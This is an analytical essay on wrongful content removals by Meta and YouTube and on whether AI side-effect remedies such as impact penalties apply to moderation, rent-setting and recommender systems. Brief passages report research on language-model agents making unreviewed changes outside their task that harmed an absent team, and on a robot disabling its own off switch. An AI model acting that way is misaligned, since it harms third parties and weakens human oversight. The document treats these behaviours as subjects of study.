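Over-enforcement means removing, demoting or banning content or accounts that should have been left alone. It can happen because a model makes mistakes, because the threshold for enforcement was set with too little weight on wrongful removals, or because a rule is too broad.

Some wrongful removals come from classifier error. For example, a classifier trained to detect nudity removed a breast cancer awareness post from Instagram, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta later improved the software's ability to detect such signals. According to the Oversight Board, over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

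The threshold matters most when the post is ambiguous. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from users whose posts it had removed as hate speech. Most of these users explained what they had meant, and a third of those said the post was a joke. Some were probably lying, but a classifier can't always tell whether a post is a joke from the words alone. If 30% of the people who write a certain sentence mean it as a threat and 70% as a joke, the best possible estimate of the probability that it is a threat is 0.3, and more data wouldn't change that. A threshold of 0.1 would remove every joke along with the threats.

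Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed," often translated as "martyr," was too broad. It covered every post that used the word for someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals, including news reports and neutral discussion, so a better classifier would only have enforced the rule more thoroughly. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase, and that the company might be removing a lot of speech that wasn't meant as praise.

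| Source of over-enforcement | If the system knew every relevant fact | If it had perfect estimates, but some posts stayed ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Disappears | Disappears |
| Threshold that undercounts wrongful removals | Disappears, because every probability is 0 or 1 | Remains |
| Rule that is too broad | Remains | Remains |

Amodei and colleagues' phrase "perfect learning and infinite data" fits the last column better. Even unlimited data about posts wouldn't always reveal what an author meant. On that reading, the threshold and the rule can both meet the persistence condition, but model error can't.

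### YouTube's choice in 2020

When the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home, the company could either remove less content or rely more on software and accept more mistakes. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that YouTube chose to rely on software, knowing it would remove some videos that broke no rules. For violent extremism and child safety, it "accepted a lower level of accuracy."

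| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The number of extremism removals comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the number of reinstatements from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

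The higher success rate suggests that YouTube was making more mistakes, but we can't tell from it how many. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and people who know they broke a rule are presumably less likely to appeal. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos that quarter, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重*, and reinstated only about 1.4% of them. The true share of mistakes could be much higher. YouTube's chief product officer cited the 44% of removed videos that nobody had viewed as a sign of how well the software worked, but that figure would also include any videos that the software wrongly removed before their audience could see them.

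YouTube did take some account of the people whose content it would wrongly remove. It put more staff on appeals, and it didn't issue strikes for most removals that no human had checked.

### Meta's error figures

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it then raised its thresholds for taking content down, switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

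As the formula predicts, Meta also missed more violations. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed part of that rise, and a further rise in the second quarter, to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted. This error rate is much lower because it measures the same mistakes as a share of everything posted, not just of removals. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reported more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook that quarter and more than 16.2 million on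 Instagram, a combined total of over 570,000 a day.

A bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. These worldwide figures are only slightly better than the more favorable end of Meta's estimate for December 2024, although Meta reported a large improvement in the United States.

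Precision also treats a removal as correct if the post broke Meta's rules, so it can't show whether the rules are too broad. Under the ban on "shaheed," removing a news report would have counted as correct. Changes to the rules also make comparisons over time difficult. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's early 2025 figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because Meta changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech in January 2025. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Both that finding and Meta's report of mostly stable violations could be true if Meta's rules now allow more hateful comments.

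### Wrongful bans

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and one case shows that human review doesn't always correct the software. A former teacher in London spent a month appealing his ban, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then upheld it. Meta restored his account weeks later with an apology, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

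In June 2025, Meta also suspended many Facebook groups by mistake. The OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* records that Meta blamed a technical error and that much of the press inferred that moderation software was involved. Meta denied a wider problem with bans.

Complaints can't establish how common wrongful bans are, since some of the people complaining did break the rules. But the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision about a permanent ban, suggests that raising the threshold for bans wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. The board upheld the ban because the user had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had missed those threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. The board also received more than 750 public comments, many from users who said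 Meta had banned them for things they never posted. Moving the threshold reduces either wrongful bans or missed threats but increases the other, so a company that makes both mistakes probably also needs better judgment.

Meta began rolling out more advanced AI for enforcement in March 2026, and by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says that in its tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If so, they reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, as one would expect if much of the problem was model error. Meta also blamed its older tools for five wrongful bans that The New York Times had asked about, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin,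 2026).

Some Meta employees disagree, and told The Guardian that the new systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be right, because an average improvement can hide worse results in some languages. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026 (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). The increase may partly reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group.

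### The museum and the wildfires

According to record 710 of the AI Incident Database, Facebook told the Auschwitz Memorial Museum in April 2024 that about 20 of its posts broke the rules on bullying or nudity, and reportedly deleted at least one, a picture of orphans. Meta quickly apologized and said that its system had sent the notices by mistake. If Meta's explanation is right, the harm was mostly false accusations rather than lost posts. Nothing suggests that Meta had chosen to accept such errors.

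The cause is less clear in record 796. From June 2024, Facebook removed posts about wildfires, including evacuation updates and posts from official sources such as Cal Fire, California's state fire agency. The Washington Post collected more than 40 examples from at least 20 fires and a hurricane (*Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West*, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin). The notice to users read, "you tried to get likes, follows, shares or video views in a misleading way" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Facebook Is Blocking Emergency Warnings As Wildfires Roar Through West*).

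Disaster groups told the newspaper that something about Facebook had changed in June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 789* records that Facebook also removed articles from news publishers in several countries as spam that month. A new model, a lower threshold or a broader definition of spam could each explain why so many users had problems at once. Emergency volunteers may also behave somewhat like spammers, posting many similar updates in a few hours. Similar behavior may have led Meta to suspend the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement during a national day of action in October 2026. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting, but Wallace reports that it gave a different explanation the next day.

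### Penalties for missed content

A law that punishes platforms for missed violations raises C_FN and so lowers the threshold. In the example with costs of 1 and 9, suppose a law adds an expected fine of 10 for each missed violation. The threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the platform starts removing posts that have a 94% chance of being innocent. Adding a fine of 1 for each wrongful removal would bring the threshold back to almost 0.1.

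Governments put pressure on platforms over what they miss. India's child rights commission opened an inquiry into Meta after Instagram failed to block advertisements linked to child sexual exploitation, according to the OECD's *India Probes Meta Over AI Failure Allowing Child Abuse Ads on Instagram* (2026). Indonesian law requires Meta to restrict gambling content automatically, and Meta restricted more than 84 million items there in the second half of 2024, but the total doesn't separate mistakes from correct restrictions. The 2025 bans for alleged child exploitation came while authorities were pressing Meta to make its platforms safer, which fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. The effect of penalties is hard to measure without knowing which consequences a platform considered when it set its thresholds.

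During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, a court applied pressure in the other direction. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts, and the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Its response to the court listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a campaign's advertising account. Most users can't threaten Meta with a fine like that. Constantin describes a couple with nearly a million followers whose English-teaching business lost its accounts. Meta rejected their appeal and told them they couldn't ask for another review.

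### How well the four conditions fit

Causation is easier to establish for wrongful removals than for radicalizing recommendations or rent increases, because the post would have stayed up if the software had done nothing. The exceptions are cases where a person made the original mistake, as with the Colombian cartoon.

The omission condition is harder to meet. Training normally counts the removal of an innocent post as an error, and any removal threshold above zero gives that error some weight. However, a platform may count only its own losses, such as those from handling appeals and bad publicity. Suppose a wrongful removal means a loss of 1 for the platform and another 3 for the user, and a missed violation means a loss of 9. The platform then removes posts whose probability of violation is above 0.1. Counting the user's loss would raise that threshold to about 0.31, so the platform removes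 posts between the two thresholds because it left that loss out.

A single threshold also ignores differences between posts. If wrongly removing an evacuation notice does 100 units of harm, the software should be about 92% sure that the notice breaks the rules before removing it, not 10%. Meta does treat some posts as more valuable than others through its "cross-check" program, which guarantees extra human review for selected accounts. Those accounts were the first Meta allowed to share videos of the October 7 kidnappings, according to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. A volunteer who tracks fires is unlikely to be in the program, so their evacuation notices probably wouldn't be guaranteed that review.

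Like higher rents, wrongful removals under overly broad rules fail the omission condition because the objective rewards them. A filter trained to enforce the ban on "shaheed" scores better each time it removes a news report containing the word.

Neither Meta nor YouTube wanted to remove innocent posts, so the wrongful removals were unintended, but some were expected. Nothing suggests that Meta expected the errors about the museum. In 2020, however, YouTube expected to remove innocent videos and went ahead anyway. Meta knowingly made wrongful removals more likely in October 2023, and it still hadn't restored its usual thresholds by December 11. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from that period but cautioned that they weren't necessarily representative.

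A more basic objection is that a wrongful removal is a failure at the task itself rather than a side effect. The robot that breaks the vase still completes its task of delivering the box. A filter's task is to sort posts, and it fails at that task when it removes a post it should have kept.

The objection is convincing for model error, which fails the persistence condition anyway. It is also partly convincing for the threshold, since a platform that lowers its threshold chooses to do one part of the job worse to do another part better. But it doesn't cover some harms that follow from a removal, such as a family missing an evacuation notice or a cancer patient losing access to a support group for 12 days. No measure of sorting accuracy includes these harms. They are the closest match to the vase, especially when they come from a threshold that would stay too low no matter how well the classifier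 learned.

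## Whether side-effect remedies work on these systems

Most of the remedies that researchers have developed for the robot that broke the vase don't transfer well to feeds, rent programs and spam filters, though they should if these systems do harm for the same reason as the robot. The remedies measure a system's effects against a harmless baseline, and people disagree about what that baseline would be in these three cases. The fixes that companies and governments have turned to, such as ranking posts by more than one goal or restricting a program's data, mostly came from other explanations of the harm.

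### The impact penalty

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing change to the environment in general, so that designers wouldn't have to list every object a robot might break. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the idea as

reward = R − λ × d(s, b).

R is the reward the designer specified, and s is the current state of the world. The baseline, b, is the state that some default behavior, such as doing nothing, would have produced. The deviation measure, d, gives the distance between s and b, and λ sets how heavily that distance is weighted relative to R.

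In the vase example, the straight route scores 90 and the detour 88. Suppose standing still scores 0, moving the box counts as one unit of deviation, and breaking the vase counts as another. The straight route then scores 90 − 2λ and the detour 88 − λ. The robot takes the detour if λ is between 2 and 88, breaks the vase if λ is lower, and stands still if λ is higher.

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the useful range. Here, lowering λ from 100 to 0 in one step would take the robot from doing nothing to breaking the vase.

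They also limit the method to side effects that would remain even if the system maximized its reward as well as possible. This is essentially the persistence condition, so nobody should expect an impact penalty to fix classifier errors like those Meta blamed for its notices to the Auschwitz museum.

### Baselines and measures of change

Three baselines are common, and each can produce odd behavior. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the first two problems below in small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) described the third.

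| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began | The robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the system had never acted | The robot earns its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | The robot opens a door and has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase |

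The deviation measure matters too. If it records only whether the baseline is still within reach, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper, avoids this by averaging the loss over all possible states:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

N is the number of states, and reach(s, x) measures how easily the system can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. If all 100 states are fully reachable from the baseline and breaking a vase makes 20 of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.2.

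*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses goals in place of states. It penalizes any change in how well the system could pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. It penalizes gains as well as losses, because a robot that disabled its own off switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal.

The future-task method from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the robot a bonus for staying able to do later jobs, such as putting flowers in the vase. It ignores jobs that would have become impossible anyway, so the robot has no reason to take the diner's sushi.

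### Results in toy environments

Attainable utility preservation passed every test in Turner and colleagues' five grid worlds, while relative reachability failed two, one with an off switch and one with a conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses. They expect relative reachability to pass with the same choices.

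The exact future-task method caused no side effects in the grid worlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. An approximate version reduced the side effects in that puzzle from three per attempt to about one.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in a game with billions of possible states, where an agent can disturb patterns of green cells while doing its task. The method reduced the damage to between 28% and about 75% of what an unpenalized agent caused, depending on the task. In a task where new cells appeared at random, the penalized agent did 39% as much damage as the unpenalized one and earned 11% more reward. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more damage in some static tasks, but an agent trained with it usually earned no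 reward in the task with randomly appearing cells.

Turner and colleagues list recommenders that radicalize users in their introduction as an example of side effects, alongside robots that break equipment. But a user's politics are much harder to observe than the green cells in their experiments, and the experiments don't address that problem.

Software agents can also do damage outside their task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models had separate jobs in a shared code repository. One agent could do an unreviewed favor for another and break something that an absent team relied on. On tasks set up as traps, 43.7% of completed favors harmed the absent team, although each change could have been made safely. A rule confining each agent to the files its own task needs would prevent these favors, but also harmless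 ones. The absent team is an outsider, like a tenant or a radicalized viewer's neighbor, but the researchers had built the repository so that they could measure the team's losses.

### Known failures

Lindner and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a system is driving a car on a highway. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, so a penalty strong enough to matter may stop the system from acting at all. None of the usual baselines allows good offsetting, such as closing the door, while preventing bad offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt.

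Penalties also tend to measure the size of a change rather than whether it is bad. In one example, a chemical plant that pays a penalty based on the weight of its waste may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

Newer methods solve parts of this problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones. Someone must still choose a baseline action and measure the harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only changes for the worse, which requires a way to identify them.

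Another limitation, more important for commercial software, is that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. That works well enough in a room with one robot and one vase, because a broken vase is lost to everybody. But when a tenant moves out, the tenant may lose a home, a school and a short commute, while a rent program loses almost nothing because it can set a new rent for the apartment the next day.

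### Choosing a baseline for each system

For a feed, the obvious baseline is the same posts in chronological order. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content than the algorithmic one but more content from untrustworthy sources. Penalizing any departure from chronological order would therefore discourage the algorithm from demoting false stories as well as from promoting insults.

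It is also unclear when the comparison should start. People who switched to X's algorithm began following more activists, so even a chronological feed would now reflect the algorithm's influence. Under a stepwise baseline, that influence would count as normal. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same flaw using a robot that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome.

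An inaction baseline avoids this problem, but using one requires knowing whom each user would have followed if the algorithm had never existed. The baseline could also encourage offsetting. If Caleb Cain would have stayed on the far right without YouTube, a recommender that had helped him leave could reduce its penalty by leading him back.

For rents, the natural baseline is the competitive price. In the two-landlord example, rents are 3.33 under separate pricing and 5 under joint pricing. Suppose a program incurs a penalty of 5 for each unit by which a landlord's rent differs from the baseline.

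- With a baseline of 3.33, even a program that maximizes the landlords' combined profit keeps both rents at 3.33.
- With a baseline of 5, perhaps because the landlords were already coordinating by phone, a program working for only one of them stops undercutting the other. Both rents stay at 5.

The same penalty therefore protects tenants in one case and a cartel in the other. To choose 3.33, an engineer would have to know what rents would be without coordination, which is much of what the two sides disputed in the RealPage litigation.

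Leaving a post online is the easiest baseline to define, but it can do harm because some posts are threats. Penalizing every removal equally would treat deleting a threat the same as deleting a joke. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a wrongful removal and 9 for a missed violation, adding a penalty of 2 for every removal would raise the removal threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, and adding 9 would end removals entirely. A penalty on wrongful removals alone, however large, would still let the filter delete posts that certainly break the rules.

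Krakovna and colleagues (2020) don't count bad outcomes that happen by default as side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. Applying this to content moderation means assuming that a platform is less responsible for the threats it leaves up than for the jokes it takes down. Many people hold that view, but plenty of legislators don't.

Penalizing change makes sense if the present state is fairly good, as Amodei and colleagues assumed. That assumption is more plausible for a furnished room than for a housing market with a shortage. A penalty on all change would discourage a program from cutting rents in a recession, as RealPage's clients seem to have done. Penalizing only changes for the worse would fix this case, since tenants prefer lower rents, but it wouldn't settle whether X users' opinions becoming more conservative counts as a change for the worse.

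### Penalizing harm when preferences change

Engineers could avoid the baseline problem by penalizing a particular harm directly. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, studied a recommender that maximizes the chance of a click minus λ times the chance that the user picks something harmful. In their model the platform never recommends harmful items, but on each visit a user who doesn't click on a recommendation looks elsewhere, where harmful items are available.

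If users' tastes are fixed, the penalty doesn't change which recommendations are best. Suppose 20% of what a user picks elsewhere is harmful. If the user clicks on recommendations 60% of the time, the chance of harm is 8% (20% of the remaining 40%), and if the user clicks 70% of the time, it falls to 6%. The recommendations that get the most clicks therefore also do the least harm, whatever the value of λ, so a company could add a harm penalty in good faith and end up with the same feed.

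In the full model, a user's tastes move toward whatever the user last consumed, while the user's original tastes keep pulling them back. Recommendations now influence what the user later looks for elsewhere, so the penalty can matter. A common way to solve such problems is to alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the user's tastes fixed and find the best recommendations.
2. Work out what tastes those recommendations would eventually produce, then return to step 1.

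This fails because step 1 always treats tastes as fixed, so λ still doesn't affect the choice of recommendations. Chee and colleagues prove that the result can be worse than the best solution by any amount.

Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's eventual tastes. They tested it with simulated users based on real film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if IMDB's guidance for parents rated it "severe" for something like violence or profanity. For science fiction, the chance of a harmful choice was 3.7% with their method and 5.5% with the alternating method, and clicks were also higher with theirs. For fantasy films, the two methods did about equally well. The paper's largest improvement, 77%, is relative to recommending films at random.

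The assumption that platforms never recommend harmful items leaves out the main allegation against YouTube and Facebook. The results also depend on an assumed rule for how tastes change, and experiments on real users haven't established such a rule for politics. The method also works by steering people's tastes, and Chee and colleagues cite researchers, including Carroll and colleagues, who argue that this can amount to manipulation. A recommender that plans around its influence on users is close to what Russell warned about, although this one would use that influence to reduce harm.

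### Adding measures to deployed systems

Platforms have long used a simpler fix, adding another measure to the objective. When YouTube began combining clicks with watch time in 2012, it reported fewer clicks in the short term but better user retention later, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

Recent experiments use what people report as well as what they do. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test on a short-video platform that added questionnaire answers to the ranking. Reported satisfaction and watch time both rose. But satisfaction data can be biased, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tested a correction for this on two ranking systems, one of them the questionnaire system. That test measured only retention, viewing time and interactions such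 as likes and comments. All of them improved, but they are forms of engagement, so they can't show whether people were more satisfied or just more absorbed.

Another approach replaces fixed weights with a target. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with about a million users of personalized playlists. The system maximized listening while aiming for a set share of streams from a chosen group of content. That share rose by 5.44%, compared with 3.60% under fixed weights, without reducing total listening. Engineers using this approach don't have to search for the right λ, but someone still has to choose the target.

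These results are encouraging for harms that users notice and dislike. They provide little evidence about harm to other people, because the questionnaires go to viewers, not to the people those viewers harass. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, attacks on the other party were about as common as before.

To protect outsiders, a company would probably have to give up some engagement. In a method described by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the designer sets a "slack," the largest acceptable loss on the main task, and the system reduces side effects as far as it can within that limit. In the earlier example where engagement and well-being share 10 units of attention, a slack of 10% lets engagement fall from 10 to 9. Moving that unit to well-being raises the true value from 3.16 to 4.00, nearly two-thirds of the possible gain.

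The method might reduce engagement only slightly on a real feed, since Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop when they demoted hostile posts. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical harms because the main task still comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order by requiring the system to keep harm to others acceptable first and pursue its own objective only within that limit.

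### Repairs that don't need the label

| Repair | What it requires | Would the side-effect diagnosis lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the omitted measure to the objective | A way to measure the harm, and a company willing to use it | Yes |
| Limit data sharing | Knowing which data make the harm possible | Probably not |
| Charge for the harm | A measure of the harm, and usually a baseline | Only by treating side effects as externalities |
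| Improve appeals | Users who notice the mistake and complain in time | Partly, as a source of feedback |

If these harms are side effects of narrow objectives, the most direct remedy is to add what the objective omits. For example, an engineer could subtract displaced tenants' moving costs from the revenue that rent-setting software maximizes, but a landlord would have little reason to buy that version.

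Limits on data sharing, like those in RealPage's proposed settlement, came from antitrust law. They are easier to apply than an impact penalty because a regulator can keep competitors' private data out of the software without knowing the competitive rent. The nearest idea in the 2016 paper is to penalize a system's potential influence, for example by discouraging a robot from carrying water into a room full of electronics, but that proposal was meant to prevent accidents. Someone who saw higher rents as an oversight in the objective would have had no particular reason to look at where the data came from.

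Charging for harm, like the tax on cars in the town example, works even on a company that is indifferent to the harm. In the two-landlord example, joint pricing earns the landlords 5.6 more but costs tenants 19.4, so a charge equal to the tenants' loss would make joint pricing unprofitable. But the 19.4 is measured from the competitive rent, so the baseline problem applies here too. Charging for radicalization would be even harder, because nobody can say how much of it a feed caused. Wrongful removals are better suited to charges, since each one affects an identifiable user and a reviewer can look at the post.

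Appeals can correct a wrongful removal whether a poor model or a low threshold caused it, and the reviewer doesn't need to know the filter's objective. They won't help if the rule itself is too broad. Engineers can also use successful appeals to train the filter against similar mistakes, much as Saisubramanian and colleagues propose learning a penalty from feedback. They caution that feedback is often biased or late, and appeals have both problems. Few people appealed YouTube's removals in 2020, and an evacuation notice is useless if it is restored after the fire has passed.

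One useful idea from research on side effects is that moderation systems should prefer actions that can be undone. In 2020, for example, YouTube withheld most strikes for content removed without human review. A filter could also hold a doubtful post for review without penalizing the account. That would spare many users a wrongful ban, but delaying an evacuation notice would still be harmful.
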